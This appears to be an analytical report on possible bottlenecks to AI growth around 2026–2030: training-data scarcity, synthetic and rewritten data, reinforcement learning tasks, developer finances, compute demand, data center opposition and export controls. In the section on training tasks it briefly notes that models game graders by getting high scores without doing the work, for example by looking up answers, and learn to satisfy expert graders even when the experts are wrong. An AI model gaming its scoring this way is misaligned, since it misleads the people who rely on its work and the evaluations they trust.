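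- **Private text.** Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but would gravely violate users' privacy. Rival companies also control different parts of it.
- **Licensed text.** OpenAI has signed agreements with publishers including *The Atlantic*, *Time* and Vox Media. Books and professional journalism are a small part of all text, so licenses add more quality than quantity.
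- **New writing.** Ten million people typing full time would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Getting more from the same text

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it, which makes it worse at predicting new text. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of small models and added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. Its simplest form is

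loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Here N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of extra passes over them. E, A, B, P, α and β are constants fitted to the results. More passes shrink the third term but increase the last one, and the increase is larger for large models and small datasets. In a fuller version of the formula, each extra pass also does more harm than the one before.

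Lovelace and colleagues' formula favors larger models and fewer passes over the data than the original Chinchilla formula. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes. Lovelace and colleagues' formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, which cut perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 20.4 to 17.7. The estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens doesn't account for this effect of model size, so it may be too high for the largest models.

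Better training methods can offset much of the penalty. Lovelace and colleagues reduced it by about 70% with strong weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorization. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained models to predict text with some of the words hidden, which helped as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

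Kim and colleagues got a larger gain by combining weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength with ensembling (averaging the predictions of several separately trained models). They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the combination would match the standard method while using 5.2 times less text. Running several models takes a lot of compute, but a single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling.

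If a fivefold gain held for the largest models, it would postpone exhaustion by more than two years. That is a big extrapolation, because the main experiments used 200 million tokens and Llama 4 Scout's training set was 200,000 times larger. Leading developers may also already use some of these methods.

### Training on text that models write

Models can also produce synthetic data. The best-known danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models become less accurate and less varied with each generation. Suppose a fact appears once in every million documents. A model that reproduces that frequency perfectly still has a 37% chance of leaving the fact out of a million documents it writes. If it does, a new model trained only on those documents could not learn the fact, and neither could its successors.

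Collapse is most likely when synthetic text replaces human text over several generations. The research that Villalobos and colleagues review suggests that keeping human text in the training data reduces the problem. Checking the output also helps, which is why synthetic data worked early in mathematics, programming and games. But if the checks are imperfect, errors get through, and using more compute to generate data eventually stops improving it.

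Developers now often have a model rewrite real documents instead of inventing new ones. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested how much rewritten text to use. The rewriting models turned web pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations.

The best share of rewritten text rose with compute and depended on the subject. For general web text, it rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% at 10^22 FLOP, where a model trained with that share predicted general text better than models trained with 0%, 50% or 100% rewrites. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100%, probably partly because the rewriting model had been trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained.

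A model can also outperform the one that rewrote its data on some kinds of text. The run with 32% rewrites used a tenth of its rewriter's training compute and did better on 10 of 16 kinds of text, though it was slightly worse on average.

Another experiment better matches the situation of a leading developer, which has no stronger model to learn from. The researchers gave each model only 5 billion tokens of human text, plus rewrites by a model of the same size trained on the same text. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, adding rewrites worked better than repeating the original text any number of times. The rewrites contained no outside knowledge, so presenting the same information in new forms must have helped the models learn it. The experiment covered only one generation of rewriting, so it does not rule out collapse over many generations.

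Rewriting documents for training data takes relatively little compute. Reading a document and writing a new version takes about four operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training. If a model the same size as the one being trained supplies 32% of the text this way, total compute rises by about 21%. Synthetic text that requires long reasoning takes more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that generating such text might double the compute for a training run, which would delay a developer by only about six months if compute grows fourfold each year.

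### Tasks, graders and expert time

Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text. The model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The grader may be a program that tests code, or another model that follows an expert's scoring guide. The task often takes place in an environment, such as a copy of a website or an office program.

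A training task is useful only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for the model, because the model learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but at a 0.1% success rate the chance is only 6%. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, report that developers want a success rate of at least 2% to 3% and may discard a task once the rate reaches about 70%. As models improve, tasks become too easy, so developers have to keep buying harder ones.

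| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive use of a task or environment | 4 to 5 times the price of shared use |
| Compute for training on one task | About $2,400 |

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that training on one reinforcement learning (RL) task uses $2,400 of compute. They assume that each training run makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, which costs $480 at $15 per million tokens, and that the task is used in five runs. They argue that saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense if a poor one wastes that much compute. Their company sells such tasks, and $15 is a retail price that probably exceeds the cost of the computing, but the argument would hold at half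 the price.

Tasks are still cheap compared with total spending on compute. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and OpenAI's projected compute budget for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion. Quality is a harder problem than cost, because models find ways to get a high score without doing the work, such as looking up the answer, and closing these loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

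Demand for expert time is growing quickly. Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to create and grade training data. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% of that revenue came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of the total to its experts. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier. Its chief executive argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models improve (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the way models outgrow their tasks supports his claim.

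The number of tasks can grow more slowly than compute because each task absorbs more compute as models' attempts get longer. Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of these attempts grows fivefold a year. But longer tasks also take experts longer to write and check, as METR found when it built its own. Models could relieve the shortage by designing tasks themselves, but they are only beginning to do this well, judging by METR's tests of their ability to design evaluations.

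### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, the base model (the model after pretraining) limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and a shortage of pretraining text would eventually limit both.

The main evidence is a 2025 study from Tsinghua University, which *Slowdown After 2028* summarizes. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. Models did better after reinforcement learning when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Further reinforcement learning reduced the number of attempts the base models needed to overtake.

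Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54 problems on average, compared with 2 for the base model. But with more than about 45 attempts per problem, the base model solves more than the trained model, because training has narrowed the range of approaches the model tries.

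Another experiment in the same post supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained models to imitate just 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, and these models performed about as well as models trained with reinforcement learning. So few examples could hardly have taught the skills from nothing.

Games provide the clearest evidence on the other side. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with no human examples and surpassed human experts by playing against itself, so reinforcement learning can create abilities when the scoring is exact and each attempt takes little compute. For language models, Epoch AI argues that more reinforcement learning lets a model do tasks it previously could not do in any number of attempts. That is a judgment rather than an experimental result, and Epoch AI describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin.

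The Tsinghua result is evidence of a ceiling, but only for light training. Its runs lasted 150 to 450 training steps, and developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for this stage. Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable also matters less for tasks with many steps, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Better reliability alone could therefore make a useless agent useful. These gains run out as reliability approaches 100%, and after that it would matter a great deal whether reinforcement learning can add new abilities.

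### Where data still limits growth

A shortage of text alone is unlikely to cause the next inflection point. On present trends, the shortage would arrive around 2028 or 2029, about when limits on power are likely to slow the growth of compute. Better training methods and rewritten text could delay it by several years, but the evidence for them comes from small models, so a moderate slowdown in pretraining around 2030 remains possible.

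The outlook varies more by field than by year. Programming and mathematics have the most training tasks, programs can check many of the answers, and synthetic text works best in these fields. Office work is next, as Barber and Denain found rapid growth in tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which developers can simulate and score at a reasonable price.

Other fields are far behind. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that public tests for AI agents cover at least one task with five or more questions in 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but in only 12 of 89 occupations among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Tests are not training data, and developers may have private tasks in these fields, but tests and training data both require a reliable way to score the work.

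Scoring is hardest where results take a long time to appear. A program can test code in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a treatment or a teaching method worked. Experts can grade a model's advice sooner, but the model then learns to satisfy the experts even when they are wrong.

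## Revenue, capital and financing

Investors are still funding rapid growth in AI compute, but they can't fund a fourfold increase every year for much longer. At that pace, the whole industry's yearly spending would rise from about $1 trillion to about $9 trillion in two years, or 8% of world output. Growth in compute will slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy first. The inflection point would come only when the industry added less computing capacity than the year before. Since chips give roughly 35% more compute per dollar each year, spending would have to fall by more than a quarter in a single year for that to happen.

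### How revenue becomes compute

Better models bring in revenue. Revenue, and the expectation of more, attracts capital, and developers spend that capital on compute to serve customers and train the next models. A developer's budget then follows a simple identity:

compute spending = revenue × compute spending per dollar of revenue

How much a developer spends on compute per dollar of revenue depends largely on investors, so a loss of investor confidence can slow the growth of compute spending even while revenue grows quickly. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion and spends $15 billion on compute, with investors covering the difference. If its revenue triples but investors will now support only $1 of compute per dollar of revenue, its compute spending doubles to $30 billion instead of tripling to $45 billion.

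The loop can also break if customers don't want a new model, if competition pushes prices down, or if a chip shortage means that extra money buys little extra compute. All three happened to some degree in 2026.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

The two companies' combined annualized revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*. That is growth of 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual pace of 7.5-fold in 2026. (The sum is rough, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own cut.)

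Growth has since slowed at both companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Recent growth | 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second | Nearly 50% in the third quarter, then about zero for two months |
| Compute spending | Close to $40 billion a year, growing 4x a year | About $50 billion in 2026, growing 3x a year |
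| Latest quarterly operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |

Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed only mildly, since 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and that it would otherwise have grown 52%. Scarce chips hurt the company's profits more. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company attributed its loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

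OpenAI's trouble looks more serious. At the end of November, its annualized revenue was about 20% below internal expectations, partly because customers disliked its new model, GPT-6.2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*). In October the company had reportedly expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI will use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than planned, and that it cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors hesitated.

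Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI are weak evidence that demand for AI is saturating, because its rivals were gaining customers at the time. Investors also kept funding Anthropic, which had stronger sales. It raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, and on December 4 its shares traded 45% above the offer price. The two companies' combined fourth-quarter revenue will be a better test of demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic's growth to have picked up again.

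Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is about to run out of money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. With the proceeds of the offering, it could pay for about a year and a half of compute growing fourfold a year, even if it earned nothing. Forlini cites a source who says OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would last about three years at the $40 billion a year that OpenAI expects to use up in 2027.

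### Is demand outrunning supply?

Customers seem to want more AI than the world's chips can provide. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that capacity using Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumed that all 3.4 million of them ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI calculated how long the chips would need for arithmetic and for reading memory, then corrected the result using 111 real test runs, in which the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth.

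The researchers estimated demand from software engineers who use AI every day. If all these engineers used it as heavily as Meta's staff, or as heavily as Apple reportedly lets some engineers use it, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The number of tokens the industry processes has been growing about tenfold a year, while capacity has been growing 3.4-fold. The crossing-time formula turns these estimates into dates, counted here from the end of 2025.

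| Input per request | Capacity (output tokens a second) | Years until low demand estimate exceeds it | Years until high estimate exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 25,000 tokens (typical for coding agents) | 6 billion | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent sessions) | 500 million | 0.8 | Already exceeded |

On these figures, chips for long agent sessions would run short by late 2026 even under the low estimate of demand. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 4.6-fold annual growth in agentic capacity would postpone the dates by about 40%.

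Prices support the idea of a shortage. Dwarkesh reports that the spot price of compute rose more than 40% from its low in February.

The demand estimate is much less certain than the supply estimate. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and smaller models keep taking over work that used to need larger ones. Some of the demand also exists only because some customers' bills don't rise with their use. The researcher Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that ten times the use costs a provider roughly ten times as much, while a monthly subscriber pays the same. This matters less for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by the token, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

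### Cloud companies are running out of spare cash

Developers rent most of their compute, so other companies have to pay for it first. The biggest spenders are Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital expenditure (capex) at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The whole industry's AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI describes as almost 1% of world output.

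Until now, these five companies have paid for their capex mostly out of their own earnings. Epoch AI finds that their capex has grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing, has grown about 23%. On those trends, capex overtook operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Outside money would have to cover 28% of capex one year after that point and 48% after two years.

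Epoch AI extrapolated in June that Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was about to, and that Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, The Next Web (2026) reports. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder.

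All five are still profitable, so they should be able to borrow a lot, but their spending will depend more on what lenders and shareholders think of AI. Goldman Sachs analysts quoted in Finviz's *AI Overdrive* expected capex to take about 92% of hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, a higher share than during the dot-com boom.

Average analyst forecasts reported by Vanguard show capex leveling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030, with growth falling from 87% in 2026 to 9% in 2028. Companies would still add more computing capacity each year than the year before because chips would improve, so the forecast implies a sharp slowdown in compute growth without an inflection point. This is weak evidence, though, because analysts have been far too cautious. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

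Reported capex is also becoming a less complete measure. FactSet (2026) expects hyperscalers to rely more on leases and off-balance-sheet joint ventures. Reported capex could then slow even if construction continued at the same pace.

### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic shows how a developer can expand far beyond what it can afford. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion. Lenders agreed to much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue surged.

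About $34.5 billion of it pays for chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money in stages, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom then covers what most of the lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

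| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Lenders' protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, no support |

The difference between 5.75% and 8.5% on the A2 debt is $660 million a year. Another $15.2 billion of debt finances five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Google supports that debt in a similar way, in case Fluidstack, which rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, stops paying.

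Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading developers. The case supports that conclusion for the next year or two, especially because some lenders accepted Anthropic's credit without a guarantee, but it is weaker evidence about much larger sums. Broadcom and its financial partners want to use the same structure for over 20 gigawatts by 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion, so 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of each deal, it could owe up to $580 billion, and lenders would have to believe it could pay after its best customers had defaulted.

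Other supplier financing puts more of the risk on Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. Their interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, so after five years at 9%, a borrower owes 54% more than it borrowed. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose that money if its revenue fell short, which is when it would need it most.

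### Depreciation and the risk of a sudden retreat

A company pays for a chip upfront but subtracts the cost from its profits over the chip's expected life, a practice called depreciation. If hyperscalers wrote off all their capex evenly over five years, Vanguard's figures would imply a charge of about $350 billion for 2026, less than half of that year's capex. By 2030 the charge would reach almost $1.1 trillion, even though capex would hardly have grown since 2027. Rapid growth in spending therefore makes profits look better than they will once spending levels off.

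Chips may also lose value sooner than companies assume in their accounts. If new chips give 35% more compute per dollar each year, a three-year-old chip should earn only about 40% of its original rent in a well-supplied market. Dubach warns of such losses in *AI Capex Arms Race* because the cost of inference is falling quickly. But part of that fall comes from better software, which also makes old chips more productive, and the shortage pushed rents up in 2026. A slump in demand would endanger lenders by reducing developers' ability to pay and the resale value of the chips at the same time.

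Losses could spread quickly because the same few companies are one another's customers, suppliers and guarantors. If a large developer defaulted, Broadcom or Google would have to pay its lenders just as it stopped buying from them. After the report about OpenAI's revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12% in a day. Nvidia's fell 8%, partly because of a Senate hearing with its chief executive.

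Long contracts add to the risk. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, close to its current compute spending. The payments are manageable at its present revenue of $68 billion a year, but they would exceed its revenue if sales fell by half.

If investors pulled back, compute growth could reach an inflection point. If the stock of compute had just tripled and capex then halved, additions would shrink by about a third and the stock would grow only 1.4-fold the next year. The drop would be delayed because builders would finish many sites that already had funding.

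### The spending ceiling

If each dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute as the year before, spending has to grow by a factor of G/1.35 each year for new compute to grow by a factor of G. Fourfold annual growth in new compute therefore requires roughly threefold annual growth in spending. The table starts from spending of $1 trillion a year and assumes world output of $110 trillion.

| Yearly growth in new compute | Yearly growth in spending | Spending after 2 years | Spending after 4 years | Years until spending is 10% of world output |
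|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.0x | $9 trillion | $77 trillion | 2.2 |
| 3x | 2.2x | $5 trillion | $24 trillion | 3.0 |
| 2.5x | 1.9x | $3.4 trillion | $12 trillion | 3.9 |
| 2.3x | 1.7x (the recent trend in capex) | $2.9 trillion | $8.4 trillion | 4.5 |

In the top row, spending would reach about $27 trillion in the third year, roughly the world's total current investment, including housing, roads and factories. Even the recent 70% growth in capex could hardly continue beyond about 2030. Single developers can grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. But if Anthropic and OpenAI kept growing at their present pace, their combined spending on compute would pass $1 trillion in about two years.

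Faster economic growth raises this ceiling less than one might expect. Once AI spending has reached a stable share of world output, it can grow only as fast as the economy:

growth in new compute = growth in world output × growth in compute per dollar

With the economy growing 3% a year, this gives 1.4-fold growth in compute. If AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, far above anything in history, compute would still grow only about 1.8-fold. Fourfold growth would also require AI to make chip prices fall much faster.

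### How much revenue would be enough

A gigawatt of AI computing costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want an 8% return, customers have to pay about $10.4 billion a year. Each $1 trillion of capital spending therefore needs about $270 billion of revenue a year for five years, before developers pay any salaries. If the equipment lost its value in three years, the required revenue would be about $410 billion a year.

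According to an estimate cited by You and Bye, the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. The next table shows how fast the market would have to grow to pay for three spending paths.

| Spending path | Revenue needed | Yearly growth needed from $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion in 2026, then tripling each year to 2028 | $3.6 trillion in 2029 | 2.6x |
| $1 trillion in 2026, then growing 70% a year to 2028 | $1.5 trillion in 2029 | 2.0x |
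| Analysts' average forecast for hyperscalers, 2026 to 2030 | $1.5 trillion in 2031 | 1.5x |

These requirements are somewhat too high, because part of the capex supports advertising and ordinary cloud services that already earn money.

People who expect AI to fund its own growth can point to revenue, which has grown faster than even the top row requires. Revenue growth also accelerated for two years as coding agents became good enough for serious work, which very rarely happens when revenue is already this large. You and Bye suggest that each new level of ability may attract new customers, in which case revenue would keep growing for as long as models improved. The potential market is huge, since wages make up roughly half of world output. AI that did a tenth of the world's paid work at present wages would earn over $5 trillion a year.

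The tripling path needs investors to pay long before the revenue arrives. If revenue tripled every year, it would be about $1.8 trillion in August 2028, when spending would be running at $9 trillion. Lenders and shareholders would have to supply the difference, over $7 trillion in one year.

AI could be useful and still bring investors disappointing returns. Competition could pass most of its value to customers, as Anthropic's price cuts have begun to do, and openly available models limit what any developer can charge. Profits can also be fragile. Before Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that a temporary discount on compute from SpaceX might exceed the entire profit Anthropic was projecting, Techopedia reports. The company made a loss the next quarter. If growth stalled across the market, as it did at OpenAI in the autumn,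 revenue of $200 billion a year would support less than one year of present capex.

Whether AI revenue can support the analysts' more modest capex forecast depends heavily on how long revenue keeps growing rapidly. According to You and Bye, growth in a technology market usually slows from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and then to 20% to 30%. If AI revenue triples once more before following that path, it will reach about $2.8 trillion in 2031, nearly double what the forecast requires. If growth drops straight to twofold, revenue will reach only about $1.2 trillion, a fifth less than required, and investors would probably cut spending well before 2031.

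## Public opposition, regulation and export controls

Governments, voters and developers can choose to slow AI even when chips, power and money are available. These choices are harder to forecast than the time it takes to build a turbine factory, because a governor can stop data center permits in a day and restart them a few weeks later. Political limits can also tighten as AI progresses, since faster construction can raise electricity bills and provoke opposition, and more capable models give officials more reason to control their release. Growth in demand can therefore reduce supply, which the crossing-time formula misses because it treats the two as independent.

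The effect also depends on which activity a rule restricts.

| Kind of limit | What slows first | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium | Construction, then the stock of compute two or three years later | Training on existing chips, algorithmic progress |
| Export control on chips | Compute in the restricted country | Growth elsewhere |
| Limit on training | The largest training runs, then capability | Chip deliveries, inference |
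| Review before release | Capability of public models | Progress inside the developer |
| Liability or professional licensing | Adoption, then revenue | Capability, until lower revenue reduces investment |

### Opposition to data centers

Opponents of data centers complain of higher electricity bills, noise, water use, lost land and pollution from gas generators, often at sites that employ few people once built. In March 2026, 7 in 10 Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data center in their area. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter, but only to 843 in the second. By then the groups covered every state except Hawaii.

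Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, count 173 new US data center moratoria in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters in November went against data centers in all but one of 41 local ballot measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centers. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

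New York imposed the first statewide data center moratorium in July. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that the order pauses environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year. But the law firm Foley & Lardner points out that the order has no fixed deadline and runs until the state finishes an environmental review. Another law firm, Linklaters, puts data center requests in New York's grid queue at nearly 12 GW.

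Texas imposed and lifted a pause on large new data centers within months, as Mesa (2026) describes in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. Governor Greg Abbott, who had signed a 20-year tax break for data centers in 2015, paused approvals to power up large new ones in August. On September 21 he extended the pause to environmental permits. Some construction permits still got through an automated filing system, and the state had to suspend 17 of them. Abbott lost the election on November 3, and the state was issuing permits again by November 16. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on January 19 and has promised a new moratorium.

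### How much construction opponents have stopped

Counts of affected projects differ widely. Data Center Watch includes delays in both its *Q1 2026* count and its second-quarter count, which TechSpot reports in *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers only cancellations, as does a count by Relae reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

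| Quarter of 2026 | Source | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Heatmap | Canceled | Not given | $130 billion |
| Third | McLaren | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap's total is twice Relae's even for the same quarter. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

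Power measures lost computing capacity better than dollars do. The 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap says those projects were worth less than the $130 billion canceled in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2025 projects' cost per gigawatt, the $260 billion canceled from January to September 2026 would represent more than 9 GW.

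Much of that capacity might never have opened anyway. If developers would have built only a quarter of it, the share the Uptime Institute expects for large sites, the real loss is 2 or 3 GW. Developers can also move a rejected project. According to the State of AI report, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted 7 to 0 in 2025 against a project linked to Amazon, but the project went ahead through the county and a state utility approval.

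Bans have had even less effect so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW due to open in 2027. Many bans cover places where nobody has proposed to build. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) finds that governments increasingly act before developers arrive.

The effect of public opposition could grow, because the sites opening now got their permits before the backlash. *US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028* (Morales, 2026) reports that capacity would almost triple if every site at risk of delay were included. About half of the possible additions are therefore at risk, though some of those sites may be waiting for equipment or a grid connection rather than held up by opposition.

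A single pause delays growth in capacity, but only a series of pauses or a permanent cap would keep growth down. If a state's capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, an eight-week halt leaves it about 12% lower than it would otherwise have been at any later date. If the state has a fifth of national capacity, the national total is about 2% lower. A one-year halt would leave the state's capacity 57% lower and the country's 11% lower. In both cases growth then resumes at its old rate, so monthly additions dip and recover.

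### Control of model releases

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Without it, outsiders can't measure how much reviews delay releases.

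The effect on public progress would probably be small. The 30 days need not delay a release if the developer shares the model while still preparing to launch it. If every release came 30 days late, the doubling time would stay the same, but the best public model at any given date would have a time horizon about 17% shorter, assuming that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

Introducing such a delay could still look like a slowdown. If the delay grew from zero to 30 days over one year, public models would make only 11 months of progress that year, and the measured doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 to 3.9 months. It would return to 3.6 months once the delay stopped growing. Developers could use their unreleased models for research, so progress inside the companies need not slow.

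### Export controls

Chinese developers have been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this. It requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

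*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule may not cut off all access. If the gap doubled and each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress half as fast and fall another six months behind its rivals every year. Moonshot would lose less ground if the longer gaps let its researchers put more improvements into each model.

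Export controls reduce China's compute more than the world's total, because while chips are scarce, those that Chinese companies can't use will mostly go to other buyers. Controls could therefore greatly change a forecast for Chinese or openly available models but might hardly change one for the leading American developers. In the longer term, they also encourage China to produce its own chips, which could eventually add to world supply.

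### Deliberate slowing

States and developers could also agree to slow down, but in 2026 they mostly agreed on principles. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that developers stop at agreed limits. This would restrict training directly, but developers have not adopted it.

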